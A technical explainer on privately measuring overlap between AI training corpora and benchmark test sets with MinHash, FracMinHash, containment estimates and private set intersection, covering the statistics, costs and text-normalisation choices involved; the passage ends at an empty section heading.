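# Measuring overlap between AI training corpora and test sets in private with MinHash

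## Training data, test sets and the tools for comparing them in private

A large language model is a program trained on a corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Evaluators measure what the model can do by running it on a test set (also called a benchmark), a list of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is hard to interpret if some of those items were in the corpus, because the model may be repeating an answer from its training data instead of working one out. Train-test overlap is the extent to which test items appear in a model's training data. Contamination is harmful overlap, which can raise a test score without a matching gain in ability.

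Anyone who has both the corpus and the test set can measure the overlap by searching one for pieces of the other. But developers usually keep the corpus private, and evaluators keep a growing number of test sets private too. One way to measure overlap without sharing either is to combine two older ideas, MinHash and cryptographic protocols. MinHash, a sampling technique from 1990s web search, estimates how similar two large sets are from a short summary of each. The protocols let two parties compute on data that neither reveals to the other.

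### Who holds the data, and what they disclose

The split between the two holders is fairly recent. Before developers trained on web-scale text, evaluation designers generally specified both the training set and the test set and could keep them apart. Now developers choose the training data and evaluation designers choose the test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes the poor public understanding of overlap to this division.

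Test items reach a corpus by several routes. Evaluators post test sets on sites such as GitHub, where web crawlers collect them. Many test sets also reuse text that was already public. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, draws on Wikipedia even for its held-out questions. And when an evaluator runs a test through a company's online interface, the company may store the questions and train a later model on them. The effect on scores can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite the case of GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model did well on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. A later check found that it solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was tested on and none of the more recent ones. The sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

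Zhang and colleagues examined how much 30 developers tell the public about overlap between their flagship models' training data and test sets, using results published before September 2024. Nine of the models came with enough information to put their scores in context. Four of these, from EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and the BigCode project, had open training data that anyone can search. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple kept their data closed but published a method for measuring overlap and some results. The other 21 developers reported scores on public test sets without an adequate account of overlap. The standard was low, since the researchers did not judge the quality of a developer's method, and Alibaba, Apple and Writer supplied some or all of their information only after being asked. OpenAI's analysis covered only six of the eight public test sets on which it reported GPT-4's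 results.

Those figures are out of date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on newer models and found that none adequately disclosed train-test overlap, although 12 published capability evaluations. The drop from nine to zero overstates the decline, because the 13 include none of the four open-data developers and the scoring criteria differ. But OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer appear in both counts, and none of them adequately disclosed overlap for its newer model.

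Wan and colleagues say copyright lawsuits discourage developers from being open about their training data. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Eight of the 13 companies received no credit for disclosing the size, languages or subject matter of their data. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring improvement on many of these topics.

Evaluators hide test sets because developers are much less likely to train on questions they cannot find. Outsiders must then rely on the organiser to validate the problems, run the evaluation and report the scores, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P4Bench*. Even a secret test shares text with any corpus that includes Wikipedia if it was built from Wikipedia articles, and a developer who wants to remove test items from its corpus cannot search for questions it has never seen. Model owners can find it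 hard to identify and filter out benchmark data in any case, as *Private Benchmarking to Prevent Contamination and Improve Comparative Evaluation of LLMs* (2024) also notes.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing checks by whether the investigator has the corpus. Investigators who have it can use simple string matching, as developers have long done on their own data. OpenAI found an average overlap of 3.2% between common test sets and GPT-2's training data, counting eight-word sequences, and for GPT-3 it found a few older benchmarks almost entirely contaminated. Investigators without the corpus have to infer overlap from the model's behaviour, for instance by giving it the opening of a test item and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues consider this approach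 far more limited, partly because a developer can train a model further so that it does not reveal its training data. A private comparison would give someone without the corpus the same answer as string matching, but it would also have the same blind spots.

### Two comparisons with different needs

The same tools serve two quite different purposes. One is to let two developers compare their corpora and learn roughly what share of the combined material they have in common. They might be about to pool or trade data, or an auditor might want to know whether two models that make the same mistakes also learned from the same text. Each developer wants to hide which documents it has, where it got them and perhaps how many there are. A single number is enough here, an error of a percentage point or two rarely matters, and the two corpora are probably roughly similar in size.

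In the other case, an evaluator compares a test set with a developer's corpus. The evaluator wants to learn how much of the test the corpus contains, and preferably which items, so that it can drop them or score them separately. It wants to hide the questions and answers, since a test is no longer useful once the developer has read it. The developer may want the result just as much, to support a published score. But it wants to hide the rest of the corpus, including whether any particular document is in it, because a list of "test items" could actually be a list of passages from novels whose authors are considering a lawsuit. The sizes here are very unequal. A test set may hold a few thousand short items, while training sets, as Zhang and colleagues note, often run to several terabytes.

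MinHash suits the comparison of two corpora much better than the check of a test set, and the reason lies in what it estimates.

### Shingles, the Jaccard index and containment

Both jobs start by turning text into sets. A shingle is a run of n consecutive words, tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or characters; the AI literature usually calls it an n-gram. A document becomes the set of all its shingles, and a corpus becomes the set of all the shingles in all its documents. Take a test item A and a sentence B from a corpus:

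A: *the train leaves the station at nine*

B: *every day the train leaves the station at noon*

With n = 3, A has five shingles, from "the train leaves" to "station at nine", and B has seven. They share four: "the train leaves", "train leaves the", "leaves the station" and "the station at".

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number in their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

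The union here has 5 + 7 − 4 = 8 elements, so J = 4/8 = 0.5. Containment is the share of one set's elements that are also in the other, so it depends on direction. The containment of A in B is 4/5, or 0.8, while the containment of B in A is 4/7, or about 0.57.

If B grows into a whole corpus with ten billion distinct shingles, still including those four and still lacking "station at nine", the containment of A stays at 0.8, so the evaluator can still see that B contains most of the test item. But the Jaccard index falls to about four in ten billion, from which the evaluator can learn almost nothing. The index works well for two corpora of similar size, where a value such as 0.5 can be read directly as a measure of how much they overlap.

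Researchers use these terms loosely enough to cause mistakes. For example, Zhang and colleagues define "Jaccard overlap" as the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the test item alone, which is containment. Real checks use longer shingles than the toy pair, because short runs such as "the station at" are common in unrelated texts. The most common length among the developers' methods that Zhang and colleagues surveyed was 13 tokens.

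### Why two sets share their smallest hash value with probability J

Intersecting the full shingle sets of two corpora would give J exactly, but would require a lot of computation and communication. MinHash estimates J from samples, and two parties can draw matching samples without discussing what their sets contain.

MinHash depends on a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The table below gives invented values for the eight shingles of the toy pair under two hash functions, h₁ and h₂.

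| Shingle | In A | In B | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train leaves | yes | yes | 62 | 35 |
| train leaves the | yes | yes | 47 | 81 |
| leaves the station | yes | yes | 8 | 54 |
| the station at | yes | yes | 91 | 22 |
| station at nine | yes | no | 33 | 67 |
| every day the | no | yes | 75 | 11 |
| day the train | no | yes | 19 | 90 |
| station at noon | no | yes | 56 | 43 |

Under h₁, A and B have the same smallest value, 8, because both contain "leaves the station". Under h₂, the smallest value is 22 in A and 11 in B, so there is no match.

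The general rule comes from looking at the union of the two sets. Assume that the hash function gives every shingle a different value, and that each shingle in the union is equally likely to get the smallest one. Call the shingle with the smallest value x. If x lies in both sets, it supplies the minimum of each, and the minima match. If x lies in only one set, say B, then the minimum of B is h(x) while every shingle in A has a larger value, and the minima differ. So the minima match exactly when x falls in the intersection:

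P[min h(A) = min h(B)] = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J(A, B)

For the toy pair, four of the eight shingles that could come out smallest are shared, which gives a probability of one half.

A single comparison yields only a yes or a no. Each party therefore applies k different hash functions to its set and writes down the smallest value under each. That list of k numbers is the party's MinHash sketch. Both parties must use the same k functions, which they fix by agreeing on a seed, a shared random value from which a program derives all of them. If m of the k positions match, the estimate of J is

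Ĵ = m / k

The fraction of positions at which two MinHash sketches match equals, on average, the Jaccard similarity J of the two sets. With k independent hash functions, its standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), so at J = 0.5 the typical error is 0.05 with 100 functions and about 0.016 with 1,000. For a given J, neither the error nor the size of the sketch depends on the size of the sets. A thousand 64-bit values take up 8 kilobytes whether they summarise a paragraph or a whole corpus. But sketches of this size are far too small for comparing a small test set with a large corpus. If J is four in ten billion, a sketch would need about 2.5 billion positions to produce one match on average.

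Andrei Broder introduced the method in 1997, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, as a way to find near-identical web pages. He called the Jaccard index of two documents' shingles their "resemblance". His sketch differs slightly from the one above, which keeps the smallest value from each of k hash functions. His puts all shingles in one random order and keeps the several smallest. The proof is essentially the same. *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash*, by Liang, Choi and colleagues, describes the version with many hash functions and studies what information it leaks.

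Broder and his colleagues tried MinHash on more than 30 million documents from the AltaVista search engine, totaling over 150 gigabytes. They grouped the documents at 50% resemblance and found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million documents. Broder judged 100 samples reasonable for this kind of work and 200 more than enough. He also described a second kind of sketch that can estimate containment, but it grows with the document. Its size can be capped, but he warned that this makes the estimates error-prone for very short documents inside much larger ones, and a test item in a training corpus is an extreme case of that.

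### The cryptographic vocabulary

If two parties swap sketches, each can test guesses about the other's text, because a sketch consists of hash values of real shingles and anyone with the seed can hash a guessed phrase and look for the result in the list. The comparison therefore needs a protocol that keeps even the sketches private.

Secure two-party computation lets two parties compute a function of their inputs and learn only its output. For MinHash, the function would count the matching positions in two sketches.

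Private set intersection (PSI) reveals the elements that two private sets share and nothing else about them. In an example from *Private Set Intersection* (2019), one party holds {a, b, c, d} and the other holds {a, c, e, f, g, h}, so the answer is {a, c}. PSI cardinality (PSI-CA) reveals only the number of shared elements, here two. If the parties also know the sizes of both sets, they can calculate the exact Jaccard index without sampling, 2/(4 + 6 − 2) = 0.25. Liang and colleagues build their private MinHash protocol on PSI-CA, applying it to the short sketches to reduce communication.

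Every such protocol makes an assumption about how the parties may misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, and defending against one generally takes more computation and communication. Even security against malicious parties does not ensure that inputs are truthful, since a developer can leave half its corpus out of the computation and still carry out every later step correctly. A commitment, which is a short value that fixes data without revealing it, makes later changes detectable but does not prove that the data were complete when the party committed to them.

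### What developers and auditors have tried

As of December 2026, there is no known public record of AI developers using MinHash or PSI to compare their corpora, or of an evaluator or auditor using either to check a hidden test set against a hidden corpus. In the comparisons on record, at least one of the two datasets was not hidden. For example, Writer ran a script from Zhang and colleagues on its own training data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 public test sets.

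The nearest case with an outside examiner is a demonstration by EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. EleutherAI hosted a non-public training set of over 200,000 documents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on mock data with the same structure and submitted it for review. After the review, the program ran on the real data, and EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing a summary. The program searched by keyword for three relatively benign biological agents and flagged roughly 60 documents, according to EleutherAI's *third party evals*. It found 79% of the relevant documents for "subtilis", the name of a soil bacterium. For "influenza" it found 57%, and only about a fifth of the documents it returned were relevant.

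The evaluator in that trial never read the corpus, but EleutherAI could read the query, so an evaluator with a secret test set would have had to reveal it to EleutherAI. The evaluator also could not confirm that the program had run on the promised data, a problem that OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* leaves for future work. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot in August 2026 that used a secure enclave (a processor region that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it runs). During a test, the enclave hid the test prompts from the model's owner and the model weights from the test's owner. The pilot did not compare the test with the training data.

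Academic proposals come closer to comparing corpora. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) and *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) both deal with duplicate data in federated learning, where several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. Those parties share an interest in a better model, which rival developers do not. A developer also has a reason to enter less than its full corpus when an evaluator's finding could undercut a published score.

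## Choosing between Jaccard, containment and per-item matching

Even two honest parties can get a worthless answer if they estimate the wrong quantity, or estimate the right one from too few hashes.

### How many hashes an estimate needs

The MinHash estimate Ĵ has a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k), so halving the error takes four times as many hashes. The parties do not know J in advance, but they can choose k with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every J:

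P(|Ĵ − J| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

Here ε is the largest error the parties will tolerate. If they accept a probability δ of exceeding it, they need

k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires about 18,400 hashes, or roughly 150 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. The inequality overestimates the number needed. A normal approximation gives about 9,600 hashes at J = 0.5 and 7,200 at J = 0.25.

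Computing the sketch takes more work than storing it. With 18,400 separate hash functions, a developer would have to hash every shingle in its corpus 18,400 times. Koslicki and Zabeti (2019) point out in *Improving MinHash via the containment index with applications to metagenomic analysis* that people commonly keep the k smallest values under a single hash function instead, much as Broder did, so they hash each shingle once.

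### Two corpora of similar size

Suppose two developers each hold 10¹² distinct shingles and have 4 × 10¹¹ of them in common. The union has 1.6 × 10¹² shingles, so J = 0.25. With 1,000 hashes they should expect about 250 matches. The standard error is about 0.014, so roughly 95% of runs would give an estimate between 0.22 and 0.28.

It is easy to misread J = 0.25 as meaning that the developers share a quarter of their data. In fact each has 40% of its corpus in common with the other. If they know the sizes of both sets, they can recover the intersection from the Jaccard index. The union equals |A| + |B| minus the intersection, and substituting that into the definition of J gives

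|A ∩ B| = J(|A| + |B|) / (1 + J)

Here that is 0.25 × 2 × 10¹² / 1.25, or 4 × 10¹¹. Li and König also derive the error of this conversion in *Accurate Estimators for Improving Minwise Hashing and b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (2011). For the two developers, the standard error on the 40% is about 1.8 percentage points.

The conversion needs no extra hashes, but it requires the corpus size, which a developer may not want to disclose. It also adds no information about the overlap, so knowing the sizes will not help if the sketches contain too few matches to estimate J.

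### A test set inside a corpus

Suppose a test set has 10⁶ distinct shingles and all of them appear in a corpus of 10¹² distinct shingles. The intersection is 10⁶ and the union is 10¹², so J = 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 hashes, the expected number of matches is 0.01. In 99 runs out of 100, the parties would find no matches, just as they would if the corpus contained none of the test set. In the remaining run they would probably find one match, giving Ĵ = 10⁻⁴. The conversion formula would give about 10⁸ shared shingles, a hundred times as many as the test set contains.

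The Jaccard index J cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For this test set, J therefore ranges from zero with no contamination to one in a million with complete contamination. Hoeffding's guarantee still holds, but an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times the largest value J could take.

What matters here is the error as a fraction of J. Koslicki and Zabeti bound it with a Chernoff inequality, which gives

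k = 3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²J)

where ε is now the relative error. For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, the two developers with J = 0.25 need about 4,400 hashes. The evaluator with J = 10⁻⁶ needs about 1.1 billion, although the whole test set has only a million shingles. It would be far cheaper to hash every test shingle and use the full list.

When the imbalance between the sets is moderate, a better formula can give a more accurate estimate from the same sketches. The usual estimate counts only the positions where the two sets' minima match. Li and König combine that count with the number of positions where each set has the lower minimum. If a small set lies entirely inside a large one, its minimum can never be lower than the large set's. Any position where the small set does have the lower minimum is therefore evidence of an element that the large set lacks. Li and König calculate that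 their formula can reduce the variance up to a hundredfold as containment approaches 1. They also tested it on the set of web pages containing "this" and the set containing "person", which had a Jaccard index of 0.09 and a containment of 0.84, and the mean squared error fell by about a factor of ten.

Li and König's estimate would help two developers if one corpus were ten times the size of the other. If the larger corpus contained all of the smaller, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.1, and the usual estimate of containment from 1,000 hashes would have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points, while Li and König's would have almost none. But the developers would need a protocol that compares the order of the hash values, and PSI-CA only counts equal ones.

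No formula would help the evaluator tell whether the corpus contained all of the test set or none of it. With 10,000 hashes, the corpus would have the lower value at every position in about 99% of runs in either case, so both cases would produce the same data.

### Sampling the test set and looking it up

Ordinary MinHash in effect draws its sample from the union, and nearly all of the union is corpus. Koslicki and Zabeti's alternative, containment MinHash, draws the sample from the smaller set alone. The parties take k shingles from the test set and look up each one in the full corpus. If they find y of them, the estimated containment is y/k. If C is the true containment, the standard error is

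√(C(1 − C)/k)

The error no longer depends on the size of the corpus. With 10,000 sampled shingles, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, and all 10,000 will match if the test set is fully contaminated.

The method comes from genomics, where researchers have much the same problem. They want to know whether a microbe's genome is present in a metagenome, the mixed DNA of everything living in a sample, such as soil. Instead of shingles, they use k-mers, which are runs of k consecutive DNA letters.

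The drawback is that the lookups need the whole larger set. Koslicki and Zabeti store it in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits for testing whether an element is in a set. The filter never misses an element that is in the set, but it gives a false hit for an absent element with a small probability p. At p = 1% it needs about 9.6 bits per element, or 1.2 terabytes for 10¹² shingles. The parties can correct for false hits by using (y/k − p)/(1 − p) as the estimate. Koslicki and Zabeti only subtract p, which makes little difference when p is small.

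The filter is worthwhile when many small sets are checked against one large one. In Koslicki and Zabeti's example, the large set has 10⁸ elements and each of 30,000 smaller sets is at least 80% contained in it. For a relative error of 50% with 95% confidence, their method uses 33 times less space than ordinary MinHash. The genomics tool *CMash* uses no filter. Like *Mash Screen*, it keeps a sample of the smaller set and checks the larger set against it as a stream. A developer could do this in a single pass over its corpus, but the parties would need a protocol to hide the sampled test shingles.

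### Shrinking both sets by the same fraction

FracMinHash, also known as scaled MinHash, avoids using the whole corpus. Both parties apply one shared hash function with values from 0 to H and keep every value up to sH, where s is a fraction such as 0.01. A shingle that is in both sets gets the same hash value in each, so either both parties keep it or neither does. If F(A) and F(B) are the two sketches, the estimate is

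Ĉ = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

An ordinary MinHash sketch has a fixed length, whereas a FracMinHash sketch grows with the set. On average it holds s|A| values, as Rahman Hera and Koslicki (2025), in *Estimating similarity and distance using FracMinHash*, show. The approximate variance given in *Deriving confidence intervals for mutation rates across a wide range* (2023) can be rewritten as

C(1 − C)(1 − s) / (s|A|)

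so the error depends on how many test shingles remain in the sample. The same paper gives the probability that the two sketches have nothing in common although the sets share n elements, which is (1 − s)ⁿ. The table below applies both formulas to a test set of 10⁶ shingles and a corpus of 10¹², with 8 bytes for each hash value.

| Fraction kept (s) | Test hashes | Size of corpus sketch | Standard error at C = 0.5 | Chance of missing 1,000 shared shingles entirely |
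|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 80 GB | 0.5 points | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8 GB | 1.6 points | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.8 GB | 5 points | 90% |

A developer could manage an 80-gigabyte sketch without much trouble, although it is ten million times the size of the 8-kilobyte sketch that was enough for two similar corpora. The smaller fractions would still reveal heavy contamination but could easily miss a handful of copied items.

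Small test sets need a larger fraction s. Rahman Hera and Koslicki worked out safe values of s for cosine similarity, a related measure that divides the size of the intersection by √(|A||B|). When the smaller set has 10,000 elements, their bound for a relative error of 7% or less requires keeping every element. An even smaller set, such as a single test item of 60 shingles, has a 55% chance of producing an empty sketch at s = 0.01. The 2023 paper corrects the average estimate for empty sketches by dividing by 1 − (1 − s)^|A|, but the correction cannot recover an item whose sketch is empty.

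The shared hash function is essential. *Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* (Joshi, 2025) analyses estimates from random subsets of two sets of known size. If the evaluator and developer each independently drew a random 1% of their shingles, a shared shingle would appear in both samples with probability 1 in 10,000. The fully contaminated test set would then produce about 100 matches, compared with about 10,000 for FracMinHash at the same fraction.

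The parties can also skip sampling and run PSI-CA on the full sets. Dividing the number of shared shingles by the number of shingles in the test set gives the exact containment. But with the protocol that Liang and colleagues use, the parties would have to exchange at least 32 terabytes for a corpus of 10¹² shingles. Running PSI-CA on FracMinHash sketches with s = 0.01 would cut that by a factor of 100 but bring back the sampling error of up to half a point.

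### Finding matching documents

Two developers may want to know which documents they share, perhaps to remove duplicates before pooling their data. They then need a separate sketch for each document. If each developer has a billion documents, there are 10¹⁸ possible pairs, too many to compare one by one.

Banding narrows these down. It is a form of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), a family of methods that put similar items in the same group. The developers divide each document's sketch into b bands of r values. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every value in at least one band, which a computer can check by sorting documents into buckets. For two documents with Jaccard index s (no longer the FracMinHash fraction), all r values in a band agree with probability sʳ. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

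1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 100 hashes split into 20 bands of five, the probability that a pair matches in at least one band and becomes a candidate is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8, 47% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.3. For b bands of r hashes, this probability rises most steeply around a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), which is about 0.55 here. Longer bands raise that point and exclude more chance matches, while more bands lower it. The developers then compare the candidates' full sketches to remove false matches.

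A billion sketches of 100 values take 800 gigabytes at 8 bytes per value. Developers can save space by storing only the last few bits of each value, a technique called b-bit MinHash. Different values then sometimes match by chance. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (Aumüller, Bourgeat and Schmurr, 2020) gives the probability of a match as J + (1 − J)/B, where J is the Jaccard index and B is the number of forms a stored value can take. The parties can solve this for J. Li and König report that storing one bit per value reduces storage at least 21-fold for pairs with a Jaccard index above 0.5. Single bits suit the final comparison better than the banding, because a band of five bits would match by chance once in 32 times.

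### Finding matching test items

Banding works well for whole documents of similar length, but the size problem recurs when a test item is much shorter than the document that contains it. If a web page with 3,000 shingles contains a complete 60-shingle test item, their Jaccard index is only 0.02. With 20 bands of five hashes each, they have about a one in 16 million chance of becoming a candidate pair.

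Ranking documents by Jaccard index can also put the wrong one first. *LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search for {Ontario, Toronto}. A list of three provinces that includes only Ontario has a Jaccard index of 1/4 with the query. A list of twelve places that includes both has an index of 2/12, so it ranks lower even though it contains the whole query.

Zhu and colleagues designed their method to search for containment among sets of very different sizes. They sort the sets into groups by size and convert the desired containment t into a separate Jaccard threshold for each group:

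s* = t / (u/q + 1 − t)

Here q is the size of the query and u is the largest size in the group. Using the largest size keeps the threshold low enough that the conversion excludes no true matches, but it lets in some false ones, so narrower groups work better. The method then chooses the number and length of the bands to suit each threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 262 million columns from web tables, using 256 hashes per column, and a search took less than three seconds. An earlier method, *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (Shrivastava and Li, 2014), pads every set to the size of the largest, and Zhu and colleagues found that it missed more matches when the sizes were very uneven.

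Grouping documents by size cannot fully make up for a small Jaccard index. Suppose an evaluator wants every document that contains at least 80% of a 60-shingle item. For documents of up to 600 shingles, the Jaccard threshold is 0.078, which is low but workable. For a book-length file of 60,000 shingles, it is 0.0008. A file at that threshold would become a candidate only about 19% of the time, even if each of the 256 hashes formed its own band.

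The developer could instead cut its documents into pieces about as long as a test item. With 60-shingle windows starting every 30 shingles, some window would always contain at least three-quarters of a copied item. That window and the item would have a Jaccard index of at least 0.6, which with 20 bands of five gives at least an 80% chance of finding the item. But a corpus of 10¹² shingles would produce about 33 billion windows, and their sketches would take up about 27 terabytes, several times the size of the text.

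For a test set, looking up every shingle exactly is simpler. A million hashed shingles fit in 8 megabytes, so anyone with access to both the test set and the corpus could hold all the test shingles in memory and read through the corpus once, recording which ones appeared. This gives the containment of each item with no sampling error. In a private version, the evaluator would use PSI to learn which test shingles the corpus contains, then calculate each item's containment. This would reveal more about the corpus than a single total would.

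### What a set measure leaves out

The Jaccard index and containment compare sets, which contain each element only once, so a test question's shingles count the same whether the question appears on one web page or a thousand. Repetition can matter, because a model is more likely to memorise text it sees many times.

Some versions of these measures count copies. The genomics toolkit described in *Large-scale sequence comparisons with sourmash* builds on work that extended MinHash to compare k-mer abundances. *The gift of novelty* discusses a weighted intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two counts for each k-mer. If one developer has a passage three times and another has it five times, the weighted intersection counts three shared copies. Developers could get the same result from PSI-CA by numbering the copies, so that the third occurrence of a shingle is a different element from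 the first.

Taking the smaller count does not help an evaluator, because a question that appears once in the test set and a thousand times in the corpus still counts as one. To measure repetition, the developer has to report how often its corpus contains each matched shingle.

A total for the whole test set also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. Suppose a test set has 10,000 questions with 100 shingles each, no shingle appears twice, and the corpus contains 10% of the million shingles. The corpus might contain 1,000 complete questions, which the evaluator can drop before scoring the rest. Or it might contain ten shingles from every question because each question quotes a different sentence from Wikipedia, in which case there may be no contamination. Even a high figure for one item can be misleading if its shingles come from many unrelated documents, since the model may never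 have seen them together. An evaluator can rule this out only by matching items against individual documents or passages.

The table below lists the suitable quantity for each use. The sizes assume a corpus of 10¹² shingles unless the row gives another unit.

| Use | Suitable quantity | Method | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how much two similar-sized corpora share | Jaccard index, converted to containment if the sizes are known | One MinHash sketch per corpus | 8 kilobytes per sketch for 1,000 hashes |
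| Measuring how much of a corpus lies in one about ten times larger | Containment of the smaller corpus | MinHash with Li and König's estimator, or FracMinHash | Li and König's estimator needs both sizes and the order of the hash values |
| Finding documents that two corpora share | Jaccard index of each pair of documents | One sketch per document, with banding | 800 gigabytes per billion documents; misses short passages in long documents |
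| Measuring how much of a test set a corpus contains | Containment of the test set | FracMinHash, or PSI-CA on the full sets | 80 gigabytes for a 1% corpus sketch; at least 32 terabytes of traffic for an exact count |
| Finding which test items a corpus contains | Containment of each item | Exact lookup of every test shingle, or PSI | Reveals more about the corpus than a total does |
| Measuring how often a corpus repeats test items | Number of occurrences of each matched shingle | Exact lookup with counts | The developer has to count copies as well as matches |

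## Agreeing what counts as a match and what counts as training data

A hash function gives unrelated values to "Station" and "station", so a capital letter is enough to make two copies of a passage look different. In a private comparison, neither party sees the other's text, so neither can tell whether a near-zero result comes from a clean corpus or a formatting mismatch. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on every step of the text processing and on which texts the developer must include.

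### Normalisation and tokenisers

Normalisation removes differences in form before a program cuts the text into shingles. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched four public corpora for items from 12 test sets. They converted the text to NFKC, a standard Unicode form that turns, for example, full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones. They then stripped punctuation and split the text at whitespace, but kept capitals. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols and kept only letters and digits. This removes differences in line breaks and formatting, but it also turns both x + 1 and x − 1 into "x1", so a test of mathematics or code needs a rule that keeps operators.

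Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a bigger problem. Developers often train their own, and two tokenisers can cut the same sentence in different places. If each party hashed its own tokens, two identical documents might share almost no shingles. The same number of tokens can also cover different amounts of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models, the smallest with a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the rest with about 250,000. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so a run of eight tokens covers less of it.

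The parties can agree on one tokeniser. *MeditronFO* (2026), a medical training pipeline, uses the one from the Apertus language model. They can instead use whole words, which need no vocabulary file, but splitting at whitespace fails for Chinese and Japanese, where a whole sentence can come out as one word. They can also use character shingles, which work in any language.

### Shingle length

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, surveyed how the developers of nine well-known models say they removed test items from their training data. Every method the developers named is lexical, meaning it compares wording rather than meaning, except for a semantic method that Google mentions for Gemini 2.5 without giving details. Developers give an n-gram length for six releases: 10 for DeepSeek-R1, 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and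 13 for the other four. No developer reports using MinHash at this stage, so a developer and an evaluator who adopt it will have no established settings to copy.

Some developers use shorter runs. The K2 Team chose eight tokens for questions, and Meta used eight when it measured overlap for Llama 3.1.

Longer shingles are more fragile, because changing one word alters every shingle that contains it. The table shows the effect of changing one word near the middle of a copied 60-word test item, or four evenly spaced words.

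| Shingle length in words | Shingles in the item | Containment after one change | Containment after four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53 | 85% | 40% |
| 13 | 48 | 73% | 0% |
| 20 | 41 | 51% | 0% |

A full paraphrase would go undetected at all three lengths. None of the published methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had found.

Short items need their own rule. A question of 12 words has no 13-word shingles, so it would always look clean. OpenAI searched for the whole item when it had fewer than 50 characters, which works for an ordinary text search. In a comparison of hashed sets, the developer would have to hash its corpus again using shorter shingles.

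The Jaccard index of two corpora usually falls as shingles get longer, because long shared runs are rarer than short ones. A figure such as J = 0.25 means little unless the parties state the shingle length.

### Matches that are not leaks

The K2 Team used decon, a tool from AI2, and made its matching stricter by raising the default length for questions from five tokens to eight. But even long runs can match innocently. Zhang and colleagues examined the text that various test sets share with The Pile, an open corpus from EleutherAI, and sorted it into several types:

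- **Quotations.** CivilComments, a test set drawn from news sites, shares sentences with news reports. NarrativeQA, a reading test, shares lines from a novel. Other matches come from songs, laws and Wikipedia.
- **Stock phrases.** Programming problems often say that "the first line of the input contains a single integer". Questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, ask what "could be a complete and accurate list".
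- **Identifiers.** The full name of a Nikon camera lens runs to many tokens, as does "the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York".
- **Leaked questions.** The Pile contains wording from an MMLU question about normal subgroups and a long sum from the MATH test set.

Evaluators worry most about leaked questions, but stock phrases can also be informative. Zhang and colleagues point out that the LSAT wording suggests the corpus contains LSAT questions or similar ones.

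In the audit by Kim and colleagues, which used 13-word shingles, nine of the 12 test sets had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items in every sample. The exceptions were BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU. Their matches were most common in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and came from shared encyclopedic passages, not leaked answers.

Developers often deal with stock phrases by ignoring common n-grams. Apple removed documents that shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, unless the run reached a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000. The data-cleaning tool documented in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* lets users set their own limit. The K2 Team instead gives rare n-grams more weight. Zhang and colleagues tried both filtering and weighting by frequency and judged the effect too small to justify the added complexity.

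A frequency limit can also hide real contamination, because a famous test question copied onto thousands of pages looks like a stock phrase. In a private comparison, only the developer knows how often a shingle occurs in its corpus, so the evaluator would have to trust the developer's deletions. If the parties instead took the frequencies from a public corpus, the evaluator could see which of its own shingles the rule would delete and object before the run. Weighting shingles is harder to do in private, because a plain PSI-CA count treats them all alike.

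Stock phrases matter less when two developers compare whole corpora than when they look for matching documents. A cookie notice that appears on a million pages adds its shingles to a corpus's set only once, but it can make two short pages that share it look alike.

### How much of an item has to match

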